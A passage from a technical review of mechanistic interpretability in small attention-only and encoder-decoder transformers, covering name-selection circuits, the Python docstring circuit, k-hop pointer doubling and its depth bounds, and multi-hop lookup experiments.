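Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of 0s and 1s, and $r$ is the attention to one 0 divided by the attention to one 1. When $r$ is 1, the share is above 0.5 exactly when there are more 1s. One failed head had an $r$ of about 4,900, so nearly all its outputs fell on a single point. Other heads failed because they attended to the 2s, which added noise. The researchers removed both faults by varying $r$ only between 0.1 and 10, with no attention on the 2s, and even these heads worked.

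The model's own output layer didn't take advantage of the good heads. When Zsámboki and colleagues kept one head's output and zeroed the rest, accuracy was 50% for every head except one. Three or four heads together usually contained enough information for nearly perfect separation, but the model needed all 16 to answer perfectly.

This is because most heads strongly favour either 4 or 5 regardless of the input, and these preferences balance only when the heads' outputs are added together. The researchers argue that the preferences help the model switch from giving an answer to ending the sentence. Training a model without the final token would test this. Single heads might have done much better under mean ablation, which would have kept the removed heads' constant preferences.

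Training the heads together didn't improve them either. In models of width 2 with one-dimensional heads, 1.7% of heads trained alone became perfect separators, compared with 0.2% of those trained in groups of 64. With hand-chosen weights, a one-dimensional head in a stream of width 1 can solve the whole task, but none of 650 training runs at that size produced a perfect separator.

Counting distinct symbols leaves less room for such duplication than comparing 0s with 1s. A single head can calculate the one quantity the comparison requires, so 16 heads can all learn it. Counting requires ten yes-or-no facts, and the puzzle model has only eight heads to collect them.

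The comparison also shows why it matters which strings an ablation affects. In the model of Zsámboki and colleagues, many heads have learned the same thing, and removing any of them upsets the balance. The model therefore needs all 16 heads for perfect accuracy, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that each head handles its own part of the count. An upset balance is unlikely to explain Enouen's results, because it would also cause errors on strings that contain none of the removed head's symbols.

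## Choosing the name that was not repeated

Adhikari trained attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of the sentence about John and Mary that Merullo and colleagues used in GPT-2 Small. This version keeps little except the names. The input contains two different names, then one of them again, and the model has to output the other. Adhikari found two circuits that solve the task, one with two heads in a single layer and one with a single head in each of two layers.

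### The task and the models

Each input has five tokens: START, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and MID, where the model gives its answer. The answer is Mary for START John Mary John MID and John for START John Mary Mary MID. The names come from a set of six, so there are 60 possible sequences.

The models have position vectors but no MLPs or LayerNorm. The residual stream has eight dimensions, and the dimensions of the heads in each layer also add up to eight. A layer with two four-dimensional heads therefore has the same number of weights as a layer with one eight-dimensional head.

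| Model | Attention weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attention layer | 0 | Probability of 1/6 for each name |
| One layer, one head | 256 | Probability of about 1/2 for each of the two names in the input |
| One layer, two heads | 256 | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position vectors | 256 | About 70% accuracy |
| Two layers, one head each | 512 | Comparable to one layer with two heads |

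### Why one head was not enough

Suppose that MID attends to the three names with fixed weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and that the head changes the logit of each name by $c$ times the attention on it. The answer after a b a must be b, and the answer after a b b must be a, so

$$c\,w_2 > c\,(w_1+w_3), \qquad c\,w_1 > c\,(w_2+w_3)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2c\,w_3$, so $c$ must be negative. Then the head lowers the logits of both names in the input, and the four absent names outrank them. A solution that treats some names differently doesn't help, because averaging it over all permutations of the names would give a solution that treats them alike.

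The argument doesn't rule out that one head could succeed with an attention pattern that depends on the names. The head that Adhikari trained didn't learn such a pattern. From MID, it attended about equally to the first two names and raised the logit of each, so the model couldn't choose between them.

### Two heads side by side

With two heads, one can raise logits while the other lowers them. A hand-built version handles START John Mary John MID as follows.

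| Contribution to the logits | John | Mary | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0 attends to the first two names and raises both | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Head 0.1 attends to the third name and lowers it | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +10 | 0 |

Mary gets a probability of more than 99.9%. If the third name is Mary instead, only the second row changes, and John wins.

The trained model's two heads split the task in a similar way. Adhikari separated the final residual stream at MID into each head's contribution and compared these with the directions of the two names. The first head's output lay closest to the sum of the two directions, and the second's lay closest to their difference, the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding a sum and a difference of the same size cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one. The split is imperfect because the second head also writes somewhat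 along the sum.

To test whether the heads find names by position, Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged embedding. The first head's attention pattern stayed the same, so it depends on position alone. The second head attended mainly to the third name under this change. Training without position vectors lowered accuracy to about 70%. A model trained this way can use only how often each name occurs, and it has to favour names that occur once over those that occur twice or not at all.

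With the real names restored, the second head also attended to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. Adhikari concludes that this head identifies which tokens matter, but a layer-0 head can't do this separately for each input. Its query at MID is always the same, and its keys at the first two positions don't depend on the third name. So for a given pair of names, changing the third can't alter how the head divides its attention between the first two.

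An average over many inputs can still show the reported pattern if the head scores some names higher than others. In an invented example, the head scores John 2 points above Mary and adds 1 point for the third position.

| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

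On average, the second name, which is the correct answer in both rows, gets twice as much attention as the first. But in John Mary John, the correct answer gets the least attention of all, so the averaged plot can't show that the head has identified the answer.

Adhikari also examined the eigenvalues of the heads' circuits. The OV results fit the proposed roles. The first head copies names, while the second has a mix of positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts. The QK results are weaker evidence. The second head has a large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression. But QK eigenvalues depend on how every token in the vocabulary would attend to every other, and in a one-layer model only the query at MID affects the answer.

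### Two heads in sequence

In the two-layer model, the third name can do some of the work before MID reads it. Its query depends on which name it is, so head 0.0 can compare it with the first two. Adhikari's labels for the two orders don't match the examples given for them, but if they are read in the way that fits the one-layer results, the third name attends more to the name that differs from it. The sequence START John Mary John MID then goes through the model like this:

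1. At the third position, head 0.0 attends more to Mary than to the first John, and adds information about Mary to the stream.
2. At MID, head 0.0 attends to both of the first two names and adds information about them.
3. At MID, head 1.0 uses that addition in its query, which is Q-composition. It attends strongly to the third position and moves what head 0.0 wrote there, which is V-composition.

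The third position holds John's embedding as well as the information about Mary, so head 1.0 must favour Mary over John. It could do this if the two had opposite signs. If head 0.0 writes the negative of the name it attends to, the residual stream at that position contains John minus Mary, and an OV circuit that reverses the sign raises Mary and lowers John. Adhikari didn't test whether the trained weights work this way.

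The evidence for composition comes from three ablations. In each, Adhikari subtracted the output of head 0.0 from the input to one of head 1.0's query, key or value matrices. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93.33% for the value and 26.67% for the key. If the intact model was right on all 60 sequences, these drops correspond to 60, 56 and 16 errors. In the abstract of the published version, Adhikari says that the layers compose "primarily through query-key interactions", but these results suggest that they compose mainly through queries and values.

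The query result may partly be an effect of the method. A model without information about which name was repeated could still choose between the two names and be right half the time. An accuracy near zero suggests that subtracting the whole output also removed a constant part, which head 1.0 may need to attend to the third position at all. Mean ablation would keep the constant part and show how much the query depends on the particular names.

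### Trading depth for width

The same task can therefore be solved by two heads in one layer or by two heads in sequence. Finding a two-layer circuit in a trained model doesn't show that the task needs two layers, even if ablating the connection between the layers destroys the model's accuracy. The ablation shows only that this model depends on the connection.

Adhikari suggests that composition may be easier to learn, since the two-layer model could have used the one-layer solution instead. That is possible, but the two-layer model also has twice as many attention weights, and Adhikari studied only fully trained models.

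Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another one-layer model whose two heads jointly compute an answer that depends on two tokens. The input contains two numbers from 1 to 4 among irrelevant ones and ends in 0. Each unordered pair has its own arbitrary answer. One head attends to whichever of the two numbers comes first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other head uses the reverse order.

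If the input contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4 and raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. The model reached perfect accuracy. Greenspan and Wynroe found that even a single head could solve their task if it had at least four dimensions, so one head's failure on Adhikari's task may not apply to other tasks that depend on two tokens.

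One-layer transformers have proven limits on some tasks. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved a limit on composing two functions, which holds regardless of the model's numerical precision.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes 28 heads, in seven classes, for the English version of the task in GPT-2 Small. Part of the difference may be because GPT-2 Small was trained for many other purposes, as Adhikari argues, but the English version is also harder. In Adhikari's sequences the repeated name is always in the third position, so a head can find it by position alone, while in ordinary text it can appear almost anywhere. Adhikari didn't vary the length or structure of the sequences, so we don't know when two parallel heads would stop being enough.

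### A circuit in a model trained on text and code

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a similar copying task in a model trained on natural language and Python code, not specifically for this task. A docstring is a description inside a Python function, and one common style lists the function's arguments on separate lines, each beginning with ":param". If the definition names load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already listed load and size, the next argument should be files. The model got about 75% of such cases right.

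Eight heads make up the main circuit.

| Head | What it does in the example | Main composition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Records at "size" in the docstring that "param" came before it | None (layer 0) |
| 0.4 | Supplies information about position | None (layer 0) |
| 0.5 | Adds a transformed copy of the current token | None (layer 0) |
| 1.2 | Makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend less to names in the docstring | Not traced in detail |
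| 1.4 | In the definition, moves "size" to the comma after it; in the docstring, copies "size" to the last "param" | K-composition with 0.2 and 0.4 in the docstring |
| 2.0 | Moves "size" from the comma to "files" | V-composition with 1.4 |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | Attend from the last "param" to "files" and copy it | Q-composition with 1.4, K-composition with 2.0 |

At the last "param", the stream now encodes that the previous docstring line was about size. At "files" in the definition, it encodes that size came just before. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match these two pieces of information, so both their queries and their keys depend on an earlier head's output. Heimersheim and Janiak inferred the types of composition from how the heads behave.

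They traced the information by replacing activations with those from prompts with some different argument names. Changing the information about "size" in the definition mattered at that token before layer 1, mostly at the following comma before layer 2, and at "files" before layer 3. They then replaced the outputs of individual heads and found that heads 1.4 and 2.0 had moved the information.

Both "load" and "size" follow "param" in the docstring, but head 1.4 attends more to "size", the more recent one. Swapping the position vectors of the two names hardly changed this, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names reversed it, so the position information comes mainly from head 0.4. That head gives roughly equal scores to all earlier tokens, so its weight on the start token falls at later positions, where the causal mask lets in more tokens. Head 1.4 can use that weight as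 a measure of position.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

The model could also find the answer by counting lines and naming the third argument on the third line, and Heimersheim and Janiak think it partly does this. To isolate the circuit, they added extra names to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. They ran their tests on these harder prompts, which lowered the full model's accuracy to 56%.

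| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 17% |
| The eight heads in the table | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| The full model | 56% |
| The full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover 64% of the full model's margin over chance, but only 45% of its margin without heads 0.0 and 2.2, which lower its accuracy on these prompts. The eleven-head version is slightly more accurate than the full model, so a subset that matches the full model's accuracy may still leave out relevant heads.

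In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) later used an automated search to map the connections more precisely and work out where head 1.0 belongs. Their circuit had 79% fewer connections than the head-based one and scored better on every measure they compared.

The scores also depend on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the circuit scores much higher when the connections outside it carry average values than when they carry values from another prompt. Scores were low when the test kept the circuit's connections only at the token positions Heimersheim and Janiak specified, which suggests a significant part of the computation happens elsewhere.

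The model was trained on general text and code, so its heads are not specific to this task. Head 1.4 acts as an induction head when the current token is "param", attends to the last few tokens when the current token is a comma, and attends mostly to the start token for ordinary words. The experiments also varied only argument names, so they don't explain how the model predicts that an argument name should come next. The docstring circuit describes one narrow part of what its model does, whereas Adhikari could check every input their model was built for.

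As in Adhikari's models, the number of layers is a poor guide to what the task needs. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the task because the four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model couldn't, yet the longest chain in their circuit has only three heads. They later found that three-layer models with MLPs can also do the task.

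## Following a chain of references

When a model follows a chain of references, the result of each lookup determines what it has to look up next. For example, to find c from a = 3, b = a and c = b, it has to go from c to b, from b to a and from a to 3. Unlike in the docstring task, researchers can choose the number of steps and see how many layers a transformer needs.

### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extended the induction task to $k$ steps, which they call hops. For one hop, the model finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token and moves to the position after it. It then repeats this from the position it has reached. With $X_i$ for the token at position $i$,

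$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\{\,j\le i : X_{j-1}=X_i\,\},\qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i))$$

The answer is the token at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$. If the token at some step has no earlier copy, the model outputs a special symbol.

Take four hops from the end of the string d e c d b c a b a, counting positions from 1:

1. The last token, a, also occurs at position 7, so the first hop leads to the b at position 8.
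2. That b has an earlier copy at position 5, so the second hop leads to the c at position 6.
3. That c has an earlier copy at position 3, so the third hop leads to the d at position 4.
4. That d has an earlier copy at position 1, so the fourth hop leads to the e at position 2, which is the answer.

Every hop moves to the left. In the paper's example, b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last a leads to the b at position 7, and that b leads to c. The b at position 9 is followed by d, but it isn't used because it is to the right of position 7.

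### Doubling the pointers

A transformer could copy the previous token in layer 0 and then make one hop per layer, which takes $k+1$ layers. Sanford and colleagues describe a faster method in which every position follows its own chain at the same time. Once the last position has made one hop, the position it reached has made one too, so the last position can copy that position's result.

1. Layer 0 copies the previous token to each position.
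2. Layer 1 attends to the latest position whose previous token equals the current token, as an induction head does. It stores that position as a one-hop pointer.
3. Layer 2 attends to the position in the pointer and copies the one-hop pointer stored there. The result is a two-hop pointer.
4. Layer 3 does the same with the two-hop pointers and gets four-hop pointers.

In the example, only four positions hold a token with an earlier copy. Their pointers develop as follows.

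| Position | Token | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | d | 2 | none | none |
| 6 | c | 4 | 2 | none |
| 8 | b | 6 | 4 | none |
| 9 | a | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In layer 3, position 9 uses its two-hop pointer to attend to position 6 and copies the two-hop pointer stored there, which points to position 2. The model stores the token along with each pointer, so it can output e.

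Layer 1 uses K-composition with the previous-token head. The later layers work more like the pointer-arithmetic version of induction, using Q-composition through the stored pointer and V-composition through the pointer they copy.

### How many layers are enough

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with a causal mask, one head per layer and a constant width can solve the k-hop task with

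$$L=\lfloor \log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers. That is two layers for one hop, four for four hops and 11 for a thousand. The numbers in the model need a precision proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. The proof also lets queries, keys and values be any function of the residual stream, whereas an ordinary head can only multiply the stream by a matrix and would need MLPs for the rest.

The formula rounds down, so it allows three hops in three layers. The printed proof looks up stored positions, which gives only two hops in three layers. A small change adds the third hop. Layer 2 can use the token it has reached to find the next link by content, attend there and copy the pointer stored at that position. Each layer then doubles the number of hops and adds one, so models with two, three, four and five layers reach 1, 3, 7 and 15 hops instead of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

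The corresponding lower bound is conditional on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture about massively parallel computation, in which many machines, each holding only a small part of the input, exchange messages in rounds. Under the conjecture, these machines need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes.

The proof turns a transformer that solves the k-hop task into a method for the cycle problem. Each edge of the graph becomes a block of nine tokens, arranged so that two hops lead from one end of the edge to the other. The list of blocks appears $k/2$ times because the chain can only move left, so the next edge must always appear further left. After $k$ hops, the chain has crossed $k/2$ edges. It is then back where it started if the graph is two cycles of $k/2$ nodes each, or on the opposite side if the graph is a single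 cycle of $k$ nodes. The machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a transformer that solves the task with far fewer than $\log k$ layers would refute the conjecture.

The bound applies only when the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$, and $k$ grows as a power of the sequence length. It therefore describes how depth must grow and doesn't rule out a shallow solution for 16 hops in a model of width 128.

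Other architectures can't use doubling as easily. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network, which reads the sequence in order with limited memory, needs either $k$ layers or a width of at least order $N/k^6$. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens before answering needs at least $k$ such tokens unless it is similarly large. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) shows that a form of attention that takes less compute can still solve the task with a number of layers proportional to $\log k$.

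Sanford and colleagues' one-layer bound for a single hop depends on the length of the sequence. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) adds a limit that depends on the number of hops, proving that a one-layer attention-only transformer with $k$ heads can't solve $k+1$ hops. The proof encodes $k+1$ bits in a string so that the answer to the hop task shows whether the number of 1s is odd, which $k$ heads can't compute in one layer.

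### Accuracy by depth and number of hops

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 128. Each sequence had 100 tokens, one of which set the number of hops, from 0 to 16. The rest came from an alphabet of four letters, with no letter twice in a row. Training lasted 100,000 steps with new sequences at every step, and the tests used 100 sequences for each number of hops.

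| Layers | Parameters | Hops with low error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 |
| 3 | 611,712 | up to 2 |
| 4 | 809,984 | up to 4 |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | up to 8 |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | up to 16 |

The two-layer model got at least 10% of tokens wrong on every chain longer than one hop. The three-layer model's error stayed within 1% for one and two hops but rose quickly after that. These thresholds match Sanford and colleagues' formula at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, though not exactly, as they claim, because the formula also allows three hops in three layers and seven in four. Between the matching values, the results fit better with a simpler rule in which each added layer doubles the number of hops.

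Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer but required far more parameters. A three-layer model of width 256 has about 2.4 million parameters, three times as many as a four-layer model of width 128 that performs about as well.

Models that were too shallow still did better than guessing. The four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong at 16 hops, while random guesses among four letters would be wrong 75% of the time. Sanford and colleagues suggest that the stream was wide enough for the model to memorise part of the sequence, and that the small alphabet kept the chains short. With four letters, each hop moves back three positions on average, so 16 hops cover only about half of the sequence.

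### How closely the heads matched the construction

To test whether the models had learned to double, Sanford and colleagues compared each head's attention pattern with the pointers for different numbers of hops. Their score is 1 only if the head puts all its weight on the right position for every token. The table gives the closest matches for the six-layer model on one 16-hop input, next to the positions where the construction's heads would attend.

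| Layer | Construction attends to | Trained head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | previous token | previous token |
| 1 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
| 2 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
| 3 | 2 hops back | 2 hops back |
| 4 | 4 hops back | 3 hops back |
| 5 | 8 hops back | 8 hops back |

A head's attention pattern shows the pointer it uses, not the one it produces, so a head that extends a pointer from eight hops to 16 attends eight hops back. The only difference from the construction is in layer 4, and the three other heads in each layer may explain it. The four-layer model matched the construction on four-hop chains, with strong alignment across ten sequences.

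Alignment was weaker where the model failed. When the four-layer model had to make 16 hops, a layer-1 head still found the one-hop position, but no head in the later layers clearly matched any number of hops. Some heads also changed their function with the task. Head 5.3 of the six-layer model attended one, three, five or seven hops back, depending on how many hops the input specified.

This evidence comes from attention patterns, not ablations. It is stronger than a single suggestive pattern, because a head can hardly attend exactly eight hops back in a random string unless earlier layers have computed that position. But it doesn't show which of several matching heads the answer depends on.

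### One hop per layer

A smaller model learned the slower method. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on chains such as A→B, B→C. Each input contained five unrelated chains, whose pairs could be interleaved, followed by a query, which was the first symbol of one chain. The model had to output that chain's last symbol. Skipping the MLPs hardly changed its accuracy, so attention accounted for nearly all of its performance.

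Over about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five last symbols. This already takes composition, because the model has to exclude the middle symbols. A middle symbol, B, is the second member of one pair and the first member of another, whereas a last symbol, C, is only a second member. The layer-2 head averages over all second members, which raises the logits of both B and C. Layer 1 has also copied the first members of earlier pairs to these positions, and the layer-2 head subtracts them. This cancels B and leaves C along with the last symbols of the other four chains.

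After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model now worked like this:

1. In layer 0, the second symbol of each pair copies the first. B now carries A, and C carries B.
2. In layer 1, the query A attends to the position that carries A and copies B from there.
3. In layer 2, the same position uses B as its new query, attends to the position that carries B and copies C.

Both hops use K-composition with layer 0, and Q-composition connects the first hop to the second. At step 400, layer 0 still attended evenly to all earlier tokens, so the previous-token head seems to have formed late, as in the simplified model of induction that Muşat and colleagues analysed.

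With doubling, in layer 1 the position of C would use the B it carries to find the first occurrence of B and copy A from there. In layer 2, the query A would attend directly to C. Guo and colleagues didn't find this mechanism, and they conclude that the model tends to learn one hop per layer even though doubling generally needs fewer layers. For two hops, however, both methods take three layers, so doubling had no advantage.

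To explain the abrupt rise, Guo and colleagues reduced the final mechanism to three numbers, which represent the strength of the copying in layer 0 and of each of the two lookups. Under gradient descent, the loss of this reduced model barely changed for about 1,000 steps, then dropped as all three numbers grew together. This mechanism alone can therefore produce a sudden drop, but because the simulation includes no other mechanism, it can't rule out other contributions in the real model.

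They also tested the language model Llama 2 7B. When they added a second chain, it guessed about equally between the right answer and the wrong one. After training on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, it answered correctly with high probability even with five chains. This fits a switch to the learned lookup, but the evidence is only behavioural. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the unembedding to a language model's intermediate layers. The middle item of the chain was clearly present by layer 5, and the final answer became more likely only in later layers, which suggests that the model made the hops in order.

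### The retrieval problem

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a similar task called the retrieval problem. The input contains the pairs of a chain, $x_0x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and so on up to $x_{D-1}x_D$, and then repeats $x_0$. The model has to return $x_D$. Unlike in the k-hop task, each symbol belongs to only one chain, so the model never has to choose between several earlier copies.

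Muşat derived a minimum depth from two assumptions. A position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and it then copies everything stored there. The query and the $D$ pairs take up $2D+1$ positions. Arranged in the order of the chain, each position shares with its neighbour either a symbol or the location of their pair, and holds two pieces of information at the start. In each layer, a position can extend what it knows in both directions, so it holds at most $3^t+1$ pieces after $t$ layers. The query has to collect $2D+1$ pieces to reach $x_D$, which gives

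$$t\ge \log_3(2D)$$

The base is 3 because a position in the middle of the chain can receive information from both directions along it. The k-hop construction extends each chain in only one direction, so its reach doubles with each layer. For three steps, the bound is two layers, but it does not account for the causal mask or the limited capacity of real heads.

Muşat gave each symbol a new random vector in every sequence, so a model couldn't memorise particular symbols. Each input contained four chains. Three models, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, learned to follow chains of three steps with a mean squared error below 0.01. In each model, only four of the 12 heads were useful. The earliest was always a previous-token head. The other three formed a different circuit in each model, and Muşat points out that three heads in total would have been enough.

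The ablations only partly support these circuits. Muşat replaced every attention pattern with the one the proposed circuit predicts, and the error stayed below 0.05. Removing one of the later connections then raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, but making the previous-token head attend evenly to all positions raised it only to between 0.05 and 0.1. This small effect is expected because fixing the later patterns hides any Q- or K-composition.

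A fourth model had 24 layers of one head each, no MLPs and chains of four steps. Muşat saved it every ten epochs and recorded when each part of its circuit appeared. Counting layers from zero, the order was:

1. After about 450 epochs of slow learning, the heads in layers 13 and 20 formed an induction circuit that retrieved $x_1$.
2. Soon afterwards, the head in layer 21 began to retrieve $x_2$, using the existing circuit with slight changes.
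3. The head in layer 22 then added $x_3$.
4. Much later, the head in layer 23 added $x_4$.

### When models double and when they step

The results for individual models differ, but the number of available layers accounts for much of the difference.

| Model | Layers | Hops | Layers needed at one hop each | Method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues, new sequences | 6 | 16 | 17 | Approximate doubling |
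| Sanford and colleagues, new sequences | 4 | 4 | 5 | Doubling |
| Sanford and colleagues, 1,000 sequences | 6 | 3 | 4 | One hop per layer |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 3 | One hop per layer |
| Muşat | 24 | 4 | 5 | One more symbol per head |

Doubling appeared only in models with too few layers to follow the chain one hop at a time. Models with enough layers went one hop at a time, even when a shorter circuit existed. Training penalises wrong answers but not the use of more layers than necessary, so it doesn't push these models towards the shorter circuit.

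The amount of data matters too. Sanford and colleagues' models did almost as well with 3,000 training sequences as with an unlimited supply, but with 1,000 they overfitted and failed on long chains. The six-layer model still did well at three hops, using one-hop heads in layers 3, 4 and 5. The four-layer model had such heads in only two layers and did well at two hops but poorly at three. The experiments differ in other respects, so a cleaner test would be to train models on the same data, some with enough layers to take one hop at a time and some without.

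Work on graphs also suggests that training can find doubling. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) looked for it in models trained to find a path between two points. In the algorithm it describes, each point keeps a set of the points it can reach, and each layer merges that set with the set of a point at the set's edge, so the set can double in every layer. The analysis counted an input as explained only if an unbroken series of these merges led from the start of the path to the answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses a similar construction, in which each layer doubles the length of the paths held in memory.

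Doubling works only when a chain's links are in a suitable order. In the k-hop task, the rest of a position's chain always lies to its left, where the causal mask allows attention. If the next link were to its right, the mask would block the lookup. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, cite a proof that, for any fixed $L$, a decoder-only transformer with $L$ layers can't efficiently compose $L$ functions. This implies that such models can't always use doubling.

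### Learning long chains from short ones

Training may fail to find a circuit even when the model is large enough to contain it. Muşat trained 64 models with one to eight layers to return only the last symbol of a three-step chain. All of them failed, with errors above 0.7, compared with about 1 for always answering zero. Another 64 models, trained to return every symbol along a five-step chain, did learn, although later symbols needed more layers. In every run, the error fell first for $x_1$, then for $x_2$, and so on.

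The order in which the heads appeared in the 24-layer model suggests why. A head that retrieves $x_2$ is useful only once another head has found $x_1$. If training rewards only $x_4$, improving a single head brings almost no benefit until the others work, as with the three parts of an induction head. Rewarding every symbol lets the model build the chain one head at a time. Muşat calls this an implicit curriculum, because the easier tasks are part of every example instead of coming earlier in training.

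Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a task that combines facts in the input with facts in the weights. For example, the input might contain the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also needs a fact from its weights, that a quarterback plays football. In their formal task, each of the $k$ steps applies a hidden permutation of $N$ items, which the model must learn, followed by a permutation given in the input.

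If $k$ is a power of two, an attention-only transformer with one head per layer can solve this task in $\log_2 k+1$ layers. It needs one fewer layer than the k-hop construction because each input token already contains both ends of a link, so no previous-token head is needed to join them. Layer 0 applies the hidden permutation and copies the link it finds, and each later layer doubles the number of steps.

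Learning the hidden permutations from $k$-step examples alone is much harder. A model that knows all but one of them can do little better than guess, so the examples provide almost no training signal for partial progress. Wang and colleagues proved that any learner relying on approximate averages over the data needs either at least $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or averages accurate to within $N^{-\Omega(k)}$. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, so the data or computation it needs should grow exponentially with $k$.

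The amount of data needed grows only polynomially in $N$ and $k$ when the model trains on examples of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, in increasing order. Each stage adds what one more layer of the doubling construction computes. Training on all the lengths at once also works. Sanford and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of this kind, with sequences that required anywhere from 0 to 16 hops.

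Reusing the same layers may also help. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) trained models only on the final answers to 32-hop chains in sequences of 256 tokens. In the reported run, looped models, which pass the stream through the same layers several times, clearly outperformed shallow ordinary transformers. A head that has learned one hop can repeat it on every pass, but the experiment measured only accuracy and didn't identify the circuit the models used.

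## Applying a function learned from examples

Besides following a single chain of lookups, a transformer can make two separate series of lookups and match their results in a later head. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced such a circuit in a small model that infers an invented function from an example and applies it to new symbols. They first posted the paper in February 2025 as *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, and PLOS One published a revised version a year later.

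### The task

Each input, or episode, begins with a question. The colours that some letters stand for and an example of each function come after it. In this episode, semicolons stand for the separator tokens:

`A S B ; A = red ; B = blue ; D = pink ; B S D = pink blue pink`

Here S is the function. D is pink and B is blue, so the output in the example corresponds to D B D. If we count S as the second symbol, the function gives the colours of the third, first and third symbols, in that order. For A S B, this gives B A B, or blue red blue.

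The roles of letters change between episodes. S may name a different function in the next episode, or stand for a colour, so the model has to infer each letter's role from the prompt. An episode defines three or four colours and two to four functions. Each function takes one or two letters and outputs two to five colours.

The task comes from Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), which compared people and transformers on a harder version that used made-up words and included nested functions, where the output of one function becomes the input of another. People gave exactly the right output in 80.7% of cases. Tang and colleagues' questions apply only one function at a time.

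Tang and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 episodes, and it reached 94% accuracy on 2,000 others. The first version of the study reports 98% for the same architecture and training procedure, and the published version doesn't explain the difference.

The test episodes contained new combinations of letters, colours and functions, but probably no new functions. There are only 60 ways to fill two to five output places from two letters, so the training episodes almost certainly included each of them many times. The accuracy shows that the model can apply a familiar function to new symbols, but not that it can apply a new one.

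### Three kinds of attention

The model has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt, and a decoder, which generates the answer one colour at a time, beginning from a start token. The encoder's attention heads attend to different information from the decoder's.

| Type of attention | Source of the queries | Source of the keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | Prompt | Prompt, in both directions |
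| Decoder self-attention | Answer so far | Answer so far, without later tokens |
| Cross-attention | Answer so far | The encoder's final output |

A cross-attention head computes its keys and values from the encoder's residual stream, which carries the prompt, and its query from the decoder's residual stream, which carries the answer. An encoder head can therefore directly change only the keys and values, while an earlier decoder head can change only the query. Knowing which stream the earlier head wrote to is enough to distinguish Q-composition from K- or V-composition.

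The encoder and decoder each have two layers, with eight heads for each type of attention in a layer, for 48 heads in total. The streams are 128 numbers wide, and the model has MLPs and LayerNorm. Tang and colleagues don't report the number of parameters, but it would be about 0.9 million if the MLPs are as wide as those in Lake and Baroni's model, which has three layers on each side and about 1.4 million parameters.

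### From the question and the example to a colour

Six heads make up the main circuit. Encoder head 0.5 is head 5 of encoder layer 0, and cross head 1.5 is head 5 of the cross-attention in decoder layer 1. A letter's slot is its place in a function expression, which is either first or third. For the first colour of the answer, the circuit works like this:

1. Encoder head 0.5, the question-broadcast head, attends from the B in "B = blue" to the B in the question. It copies the position it finds there, which is the third slot. This step involves no composition.
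2. Encoder head 1.1, the primitive-pairing head, attends from "blue" to that B and copies the slot to "blue". This is V-composition with head 0.5.
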